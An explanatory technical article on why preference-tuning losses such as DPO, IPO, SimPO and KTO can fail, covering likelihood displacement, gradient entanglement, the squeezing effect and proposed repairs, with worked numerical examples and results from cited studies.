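# How the loss, the preference data and the starting model jointly cause preference tuning to fail

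## Preference tuning and what a pairwise loss leaves open

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers use this stage to make models more helpful, more accurate and safer. The most widely used method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), is popular largely because it is only slightly more complicated than ordinary training by imitation. DPO and similar methods also fail in some odd ways. Several of these failures arise because the training objective depends only on the difference between two scores, and very different models can have the same difference.

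### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

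Here $\pi$ is the model (often called the "policy"), $n$ is the number of tokens, and $y_{<i}$ is the answer before token $i$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fall of one nat in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of ten nats divides it by about 22,000.

Whole answers have tiny probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of about 0.37, the whole answer has a log-probability of about −100 nats, or a probability of roughly one in $10^{43}$. This is normal, because the probabilities of an enormous number of possible answers must sum to one.

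*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional order of training. Pretraining maximises the log-probability of the next token over a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but uses narrower data, often instructions with suitable responses, so the model learns to imitate given answers token by token. Preference tuning usually follows, and it is attractive because SFT contains no examples of what to avoid and needs somebody to supply good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

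### How a preference dataset comes about

In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick the one they prefer. The prompt, the preferred ("chosen") answer and the other ("rejected") answer form a preference pair. Many later datasets replace the human labellers with a model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and for some experiments drew five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train. A separate ranking model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer.

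Preference data is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from other models or from people. Reusing a public dataset normally means training on off-policy data. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) stress that in either case a pair records only that one answer is better than the other, and the better one may still be poor.

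### The derivation of DPO

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and heavier procedure. RLHF begins by fitting a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number for its quality. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

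$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing".

Real judges can violate this assumption. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any three answers A, B and C, it requires the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A to sum to zero. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, violates this condition. Preferences that follow a consistent ranking can also violate it, because if A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, A must beat C with log-odds of exactly 2. A bigger model does not remove the error that results when judges depart from this condition.

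With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually a copy of the model at the start of tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference. It is the average difference, in nats, between the log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference assign to answers written by the trained model. Beta is the penalty per nat. The penalty is meant to keep the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and to stop it from settling on a single high-reward answer.

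This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. It is hard to use directly because the rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to compute it.

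Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so both answers of a pair share it, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label, and the DPO loss for one pair follows:

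$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l\big), \qquad \rho = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho$ is an answer's log-ratio, the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, with $\rho_w$ for the chosen answer and $\rho_l$ for the rejected one. Each of the two terms inside the brackets of the loss is an implicit reward, which is beta times the answer's log-ratio. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training, so the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to supervised learning.

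At the first step the trained model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Each update moves the parameters along the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's. The loss scales this step by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5, so pairs that already have a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

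The margin is beta times the number of nats by which tuning moves the two answers apart. For a margin of 2, the answers must move 20 nats apart when beta is 0.1 and 200 nats apart when beta is 0.01. A small beta therefore lets the model move far from the reference model.

A large beta restrains the policy less than the derivation suggests, though. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider two answers, one of which is always preferred. Bradley-Terry can express a 100% preference only through an infinite reward gap, so the DPO optimum gives the other answer a probability of zero at any beta. Real datasets come close to this case because most pairs have only one label. They suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem in practice because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly. Raheja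 and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that the KL penalty in DPO holds only at the optimum and isn't enforced during training.

### IPO, SimPO and KTO

DPO has dozens of variants. Among them, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) change its main components. In the formulas below, $\rho$ is again an answer's log-ratio, $\ell$ is its log-probability $\log \pi_\theta$, and $n$ is its length in tokens.

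| Loss | Formula | Reference model | Length normalisation | Target margin | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l)$ | yes | no | none | pairs |
| IPO | $\left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | yes | no | $\frac{1}{2\tau}$ | pairs |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\ell_w - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\ell_l - \gamma\right)$ | no | yes | $\gamma$ | pairs |
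| KTO | good answer: $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))]$; bad answer: $\lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))]$ | yes | no | none | single answers, good or bad |

IPO is the reply of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues to the runaway gap. Its squared loss pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target and penalises overshooting as well as falling short. In their two-answer example, with a reference model that splits its probability evenly, IPO leaves the winner at 62% when $\tau$ is 1 and at 99% when $\tau$ is 0.1, whereas DPO goes to 100% every time. (Papers scale this formula differently. Raheja and Pochhi, for instance, multiply the log-ratios by beta and set the target to 1.)

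SimPO addresses a different problem. DPO's implicit reward depends on a reference model, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone, so a high implicit reward need not mean that the model is likely to write the answer. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore uses that average as the score. Dividing by the number of tokens, called length normalisation, keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they have more terms in the sum. Because the scores are per-token averages, SimPO's beta (typically 2.0 to 2.5) is not comparable with DPO's 0.1.

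KTO uses individual answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. Its loss compares each answer's log-ratio with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues compute this estimate with little compute by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ balance the two kinds of label. Because KTO compares each answer with a reference point rather than with another answer, it is not strictly a contrastive loss.

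### One gap, three models

Suppose the chosen and the rejected answer are both 100 tokens long and both start at −100 nats. Beta is 0.1. Training can end in any of these states:

| Change in nats (chosen, rejected) | Implicit rewards | Margin | DPO loss | Typical token probability in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10, −10 | +1, −1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.37 → 0.41 |
| +30, +10 | +3, +1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.37 → 0.50 |
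| −10, −30 | −1, −3 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.37 → 0.33 |

The gap is 20 nats in every row, so the loss is always $-\log\sigma(2)$, about 0.127, and the weight on further updates is also the same. In the top row, training has made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, as most people expect. In the middle row, both answers have become more likely, the rejected one by a factor of 22,000. In the bottom row, the preferred answer has become less likely, which is known as likelihood displacement. Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO update in terms of the top row. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues list all three cases and warn that they may produce "vastly different models".

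Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the underlying property likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities does not change the DPO loss. The same cancellation that conveniently removes $Z(x)$ causes this defect. According to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), a constant that depends only on the prompt also drops out when judges rank several answers at once, so longer rankings do not fix the problem.

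IPO has the same property. With its target set to 20 nats, all three rows have zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio between the two answers' probabilities near the reference model's ratio but does not constrain each probability individually. SimPO also gives all three rows the same loss when the answers are equally long. When the lengths differ, its loss stays the same if both answers' log-probabilities shift by the same amount per token, so a 200-token answer can fall by 200 nats while the 100-token answer it is paired with falls by 100. KTO's loss does vary between the rows. With $z_0$ held at zero and both weights at 1, the combined loss for the two answers is 0.54 in the top row and 0.78 in each of the other two.

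Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by a prompt-dependent constant lead to the same optimal model, but this doesn't make losing the constant harmless when the data covers only some of the possible answers. The proof relies on probabilities summing to one, which makes it impossible to add 10 nats to the log-probability of every possible answer. A preference dataset usually contains only two answers per prompt, and the log-probabilities of both can rise by 10 nats as long as the remaining answers lose enough probability.

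Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a toy example with three possible answers, all equally probable under the reference model, where judges compare only the first two. The IPO loss then fixes only the ratio between those two answers' probabilities. If that ratio has to be 2.7, a model that gives the three answers probabilities of about 60%, 22% and 18% is optimal, but so is one that gives them about 6%, 2% and 92%. The second model nearly always gives the third answer, which no judge has looked at.

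Guo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by starting from the DPO loss over all possible answers. They split it into a term that rewards each answer for winning and a regulariser that ties the model to the reference. The regulariser determines the absolute probabilities when it is computed over every answer, but standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, which leaves them undetermined. The loss they propose, PRO, treats all unlabelled answers as one extra answer, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers.

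The slack also affects the most common training metric, reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. All three rows of the table count as correct. Wills and colleagues show that this kind of accuracy compares changes relative to the reference model, so it can be perfect while both answers lose probability or while the rejected answer remains more probable than the chosen one.

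### The loss, the pairs and the starting model

That last possibility depends on the starting model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers as the reference model's gap plus the reward gap divided by beta. With a reward gap of 2 and beta at 0.1, tuning adds 20 nats to the reference model's gap. The chosen answer therefore ends 15 nats ahead if it started 5 nats behind, but is still 10 nats behind if it started 30 behind. The loss is 0.127 in both cases. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO has the same dependence, since its target is added to the reference model's gap.

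Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the DPO and RLHF optima coincide whenever a best-fitting finite reward exists. When the reference model is not good enough, the RLHF optimum has the same reversed ranking as the DPO optimum. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough therefore seems too strong. It does follow that the final ranking cannot be inferred from a low loss without checking the initial ranking.

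The outcome of a run therefore depends on the loss, the preference pairs and the starting model. The loss sets the gap it pushes for, and possibly a level as well. The pairs determine which answers the gap separates and how much the two overlap. The starting model supplies the initial probabilities, and its parameters determine how a push on one answer affects others, and hence which row of the table the run ends up in. The loss alone doesn't determine which row is desirable, because raising the probability of the chosen answers helps if they are better than what the model already writes and does harm if they are worse. This is why anchored losses specify the direction of each change.

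Comparisons between losses suggest that their relative performance depends on the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO needed a round of SFT beforehand for its best results, while KTO on the larger Llama models (13 and 30 billion parameters) did about as well without it. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs on one family of models, Qwen 2.5, with shared code, and tested them mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO came last among the preference losses, with 38.7% of problems correct against 49.1% for DPO. At 7 billion it came first, with 85.8% against 83.9%. This is good evidence that a ten-point deficit on one starting model can disappear on another, but poor evidence that SimPO is the better loss for large models, because its lead at 7 billion is small and the spread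 between methods nearly vanished on other benchmarks.

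## Why the preferred answer can lose probability

DPO often makes the chosen answer less likely, even though part of its update pushes that answer's probability up. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), DPO training on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, lowered the log-probability of both summaries. The rejected summary's log-probability fell further, so the margin between the two grew and the loss improved.

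The chosen answer can lose probability because the downward push on the rejected answer also affects it, both through the parameters the two answers share and through the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities that sum to one. DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart, however large the margin between them, so these side effects can accumulate for as long as training continues.

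### Equal pushes, unequal gradients

With a step size of $\eta$, the DPO update described earlier changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(g_w - g_l\big)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and the rejected answer's log-probability. Both have the same weight, so the loss treats the two log-probabilities symmetrically.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. They find that the loss is steeper in the rejected answer's probability than in the chosen answer's by a factor of $\pi_w/\pi_l$. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 500. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the slope with respect to it goes to infinity (for beta below 1), and the slope with respect to the chosen probability goes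 to zero. They conclude that the rejected answer's probability drops drastically, that DPO degrades into merely suppressing that answer, and that the lost probability disperses over answers outside the dataset (the three Ds of the title).

The predicted pattern does occur, but this derivation overstates the imbalance. Training adjusts probabilities only through the model's parameters, and a small softmax probability moves roughly in proportion to its own size, which cancels the loss's extra steepness at small probabilities. The gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows. The same objection applies to Yan and colleagues' comparison with reward models, whose gradients they call balanced. They differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to rewards, and DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its implicit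 rewards.

The gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ still tend to differ in length. As a token's raw score (its logit) changes, its log-probability changes at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The rate is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.99 for a token at 1%. Unlikely answers therefore tend to have longer gradients, and training makes the rejected answer less and less likely. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was longer. The chosen answer's log-probability also cannot exceed zero, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit.

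Yan and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that picks among ten answers to each of four prompts. Four answers serve as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. The eight answers in the data each start with a probability of 12%. DPO at first makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later in the 500 passes through the data, the chosen answers also lose probability, and the two unseen answers gain it. The damage is milder when the chosen and rejected answers both start out likely than when both start at 2%, a setup that imitates off-policy data.

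The next experiment tested the same four combinations on two Baichuan2 language models, using mathematics problems. The on-policy chosen and rejected answers were the best and worst of the model's own eight attempts, as judged by GPT-4. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's reference solutions, and the rejected ones came from an older, weaker model. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

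| Training pairs | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both answers on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen off-policy, rejected on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Chosen on-policy, rejected off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both answers off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs did best on both models and lowered the rejected answers' log-probability most slowly. The 13B results fit the theory well, but the 33B results fit it less well because fully off-policy pairs beat both mixtures and came within a point of on-policy pairs. The data sources also differ in answer quality and in how much the two answers in a pair have in common, so the comparison doesn't test the gradient argument in isolation.

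### When the two gradients overlap

Yuan and colleagues give an exact condition for the chosen answer to fall, at least for small steps. To first order, an answer's log-probability changes by the inner product of its gradient with the parameter step. With $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-\text{margin})$, this gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

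The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. It appears in both expressions, so the change in each answer's probability depends on the other answer's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The chosen answer's probability falls when the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected answer's probability rises when it exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$.

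| Inner product | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above $\|g_w\|^2$, below $\|g_l\|^2$ | falls | falls further |
| Above $\|g_l\|^2$, below $\|g_w\|^2$ | rises further | rises |

The margin grows in every row, which can be checked by subtracting the rejected answer's change from the chosen answer's. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2 and their inner product is 1.5. Then, in units of $C$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected answer's by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The margin grows by 2 even though the chosen answer becomes less likely.

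Dividing the condition by the gradients' lengths shows that the chosen answer loses probability when the cosine of the angle between the gradients is greater than $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$, which is 0.5 in this example. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, overlap cannot cause this loss when the gradients are equally long. Displacement requires both a strong overlap and a longer gradient for the rejected answer, which is why one of the repairs Yuan and colleagues suggest is to normalise the two gradients.

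Shared wording produces overlap. When two answers differ in one word and then continue identically, DPO pushes each later token up after the chosen beginning and down after the rejected one. The two contexts are so similar that the model handles them with much the same parameters. If the model gives a shared token 90% probability after the chosen beginning and 70% after the rejected one, the upward push is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.3, so the token loses probability in both contexts. The probability of the differing word still moves in the intended direction, but losses across a long identical ending can outweigh this gain. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, assuming that the shared tokens are at least as likely in the chosen answer as in the rejected one.

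One experiment tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, an early, small language model, by training it to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers consisted only of "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen answer's log-probability rose. When the word "sentiment" followed the label, the log-probability fell, and it fell further when a longer shared phrase followed. The gradients of the differing words pointed in opposite directions, while those of some identical words had a cosine close to 1. The experiment was small, but it changed one thing at a time, and the results followed the predicted order. They suggest that a dataset of lightly edited answers is particularly prone to displacement under plain DPO, even though it looks ideal because it isolates the relevant difference.

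### The squeezing effect

If the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, 2024) show that much of this probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect, and a single softmax is enough to produce it.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and push token D down. A gradient step of size $s$ changes the logits as follows:

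$$\Delta z_D = -s\,(1 - p_D), \qquad \Delta z_i = +s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

With $s = 1$, the logit of D falls by 0.99, while those of A, B and C rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, so A, the most likely token, gets the largest rise. Multiplying each old probability by $e^{\Delta z}$ gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.098 and 0.004 for A, B, C and D. Dividing these by their sum, 1.756, gives the new probabilities.

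| Token | Before | Push D down | Push A down | Push B up and D down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% | 40.7% |
| C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Pushing D down frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet A gains more than ten points. The rest comes from B and C, which were not targeted. If B begins a good answer, that answer has lost almost a third of its probability. Pushing down the likely token A does much less harm, because all the other tokens gain. Ren and Sutherland prove that the pushed token always falls and that the most likely of the others always rises. The tokens in between tend to lose probability when the distribution is peaked and the pushed token is already unlikely.

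Off-policy data often meets both conditions, because the model would rarely have written the rejected answer itself and supervised fine-tuning has sharpened its predictions. On-policy rejected answers are more like token A.

The last column of the table shows that when training pushes B up and D down in exactly the same context, the side effects cancel and B doubles its share. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. In a real pair, the two answers share a context only until their first differing token. After that, each push acts in its own context and partly affects the other answer's context through the model's shared parameters.

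Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases, answers to other questions and random sentences. Under DPO, all of these probabilities eventually fell, although those of the chosen answers sometimes rose at first. The gain went to the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight passes through the data. A string of individually likely tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharper distribution may explain why DPO-trained models sometimes repeat phrases. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the other answers decline faster, as the softmax argument predicts.

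The same reasoning led them to a counterintuitive fix, which is to fine-tune on the rejected answers as well before starting DPO. This raises the probability of those answers, so DPO no longer pushes down answers that are already improbable. On a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method slightly hurt at first, winning 47% of comparisons against ordinary fine-tuning. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. Both judges favored the method, but the nine-point difference between them leaves the size of the gain uncertain. The method also trains the model to produce rejected answers, which would be hard to justify if those answers were dangerous.

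Later work extends this diagnosis. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that process images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO's weighting often still lets the update push the rejected answer down. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where downward pushes make errors grow quickly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples new answers in every round, and derives a score that can flag harmful tokens before an update.

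### No margin is large enough

These side effects matter more when each pair has one fixed label, because DPO then keeps widening the margin after it has separated the answers. A larger margin always lowers the loss, so the best margin is infinite whatever beta is, as in the two-answer example of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They point out that this can happen even when people disagree about which answer is better. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three independent judges will all choose it about half the time, and the dataset will then record a 100% preference.

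In small simulations with three possible answers, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO gave all the probability to an answer that won every comparison and none to an answer that never won, however strong the regularisation was. The second result is more worrying for language models, because most answers in a preference dataset appear only once, and about half of those lose their only comparison.

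An infinite margin also allows some bad solutions. The DPO loss approaches zero when the rejected answer's probability does, as long as the chosen answer keeps any positive probability. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer one time in a million, never gives the rejected answer, and gives some unlabelled answer the rest of the time. It has the same loss as a model that always gives the chosen answer. Training can even drive the chosen answer's probability towards zero, provided that the rejected answer's probability approaches zero faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites Fisch and colleagues (2025) for this case, where both probabilities approach zero.

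Developers usually stop after one or a few passes through the data, so no run reaches this limit. The argument mainly shows that a falling loss is no reason to keep training.

IPO stops rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers once the gap reaches a finite target, but both answers can still lose probability. On TL;DR, Yuan and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token fell for both chosen and rejected summaries under IPO and SimPO.

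### Giving the chosen answer more weight

The most direct repair is to add a likelihood term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which is simply the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. Several methods include one, among them CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF. The gradient condition shows what it does. If the update gives the chosen gradient a weight of $d_w$ and the rejected gradient a weight of $d_l$, the chosen answer rises as long as

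$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \le \frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

In DPO, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 1. Adding a likelihood term raises $d_w$ without changing $d_l$, so the chosen answer can still gain probability when it overlaps more with the rejected one. In the TL;DR experiments, every loss with explicit protection for the chosen answer raised its log-probability.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this protection only when it is needed. It subtracts a penalty from the chosen answer's score when that answer is less likely than it was under the reference model:

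$$\text{margin}_{\text{DPOP}} = \beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w)$$

In the earlier example, the log-probability of the chosen answer fell by 10 nats and that of the rejected answer by 30, which gave a DPO margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127 with beta at 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, DPO-Positive subtracts 2 from the margin, so the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693 and separating the answers in this way no longer reduces it.

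Protecting the chosen answer can also make the rejected one more likely. In this example, $d_w/d_l$ is (0.1 + 0.2)/0.1 = 3. With that ratio and the earlier gradients, which have lengths 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.5, the chosen answer changes by 3 − 1.5 = +1.5 and the rejected answer by 4.5 − 4 = +0.5, so both become more likely. This may be harmless in mathematics, where a rejected solution often differs from a correct one by a single slip, but it may be a problem in safety training, where the main purpose may be to make the rejected answer rare.

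An ordinary likelihood term can also dominate late in training, because its weight stays fixed while the gradient from the preference loss shrinks as the margin grows. Preference tuning then becomes imitation of the chosen answers, which helps only if those answers are worth imitating. The likelihood term doesn't guarantee usable text either, since runs that include it can still collapse onto a single token.

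Length normalisation also changes the ratio. In SimPO, $d_w/d_l$ is the length of the rejected answer divided by the length of the chosen one. This helps when one answer's gradient is much larger only because the answer has more tokens, but not when the two answers are equally long.

### Keeping the training answers does not keep everything else

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of a likelihood term. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 synthetic pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO plus a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5. In 378 of the pairs, the chosen answer was long and analytical, and the rejected answer was a shortened version without its figures and dates. The other 171 pairs contrasted a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool. Yuan ran the training with eight random seeds and chose the main analysis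 before seeing the results of six of them.

The term kept the chosen answers almost exactly where they had started. By the end, the average margin was about 7, and at least 96% of it came from pushing down the rejected answers. With a beta of 0.5 and scores averaged per token, a margin of 7 means that the average rejected token had become about a million times less likely relative to the reference model. (The margin was only about 3 when Yuan loaded the same trained weights onto an unquantised copy of the model, so its size depends heavily on numerical precision.)

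Yuan then tested three tasks that needed short answers in an exact format. The preference data included examples of one of these tasks, tool calling, but not of the other two.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability of correct answers, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a text | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 nats |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 nats |
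| Choosing one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 nats |

The model became much worse at choosing labels even though the chosen training answers had lost no probability, so monitoring only their log-probability would have missed the decline. Much of the decline came early. Accuracy was already down to 58.7% when the margin reached 3, partly because the model had begun to invent labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". It later made fewer of these format errors but more often chose a valid but wrong label.

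Yuan's result shows that keeping the probability of the chosen answers from falling is not enough to preserve a model's other abilities. It doesn't show that lowering the probability of the rejected answers caused the damage, because Yuan did not train a comparison model without the likelihood term, and imitating long analytical answers could itself make a model worse at giving one-word labels. The answers in each pair were also unusually easy to tell apart. Yuan did not test refusals, where Razin and colleagues had found that displacement can be catastrophic.

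### Changing the penalty for drift

Pipano and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the KL divergence, which is the source of the logarithm in DPO. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences. An f-divergence averages some function $f(t)$ over the reference model's answers, where $t$ is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. For KL, $f(t) = t \log t$.

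This function is zero at $t = 1$, where the model has not changed, but its minimum is at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. This does no harm if the penalty covers every possible answer, because the probabilities must sum to one and so cannot all shrink. However, Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty objective that applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. Under that objective, reducing the probabilities of the dataset's answers to 37% of their original values lowers the penalty, and the lost probability can move to unlabelled answers without being penalized.

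The theorem assumes that for every answer in the dataset, some unlabelled answer has at least as high a reward. With only two labelled answers per prompt, this is nearly always true. Any optimum of the faulty objective then reduces every answer in the dataset, chosen or rejected, to at most 37% of its reference probability, a fall of at least one nat in log probability. The DPO loss cannot distinguish the faulty objective from the intended one, so its design permits displacement. However, the theorem does not prove that a given training run will reach an optimum of the faulty objective.

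The remedy is to choose a function whose minimum is at 1 or above. It must also fall infinitely steeply at $t = 0$, or the shortcut that makes DPO tractable stops working. Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at exactly 1, and call the resulting method SquaredPO. Its implicit reward is

$$r = \beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}$$

When an answer has become less likely, $t$ is small, and dividing by it magnifies the change. A fall of 3 nats changes the implicit reward by −3 beta in DPO and by about −60 beta in SquaredPO. SquaredPO therefore heavily penalizes losing probability on the chosen answer, and a small fall in the rejected answer's probability is enough to produce a large margin. The reward peaks when an answer has gained one nat and then declines, so raising the chosen answer's probability beyond that point does not reduce the loss.

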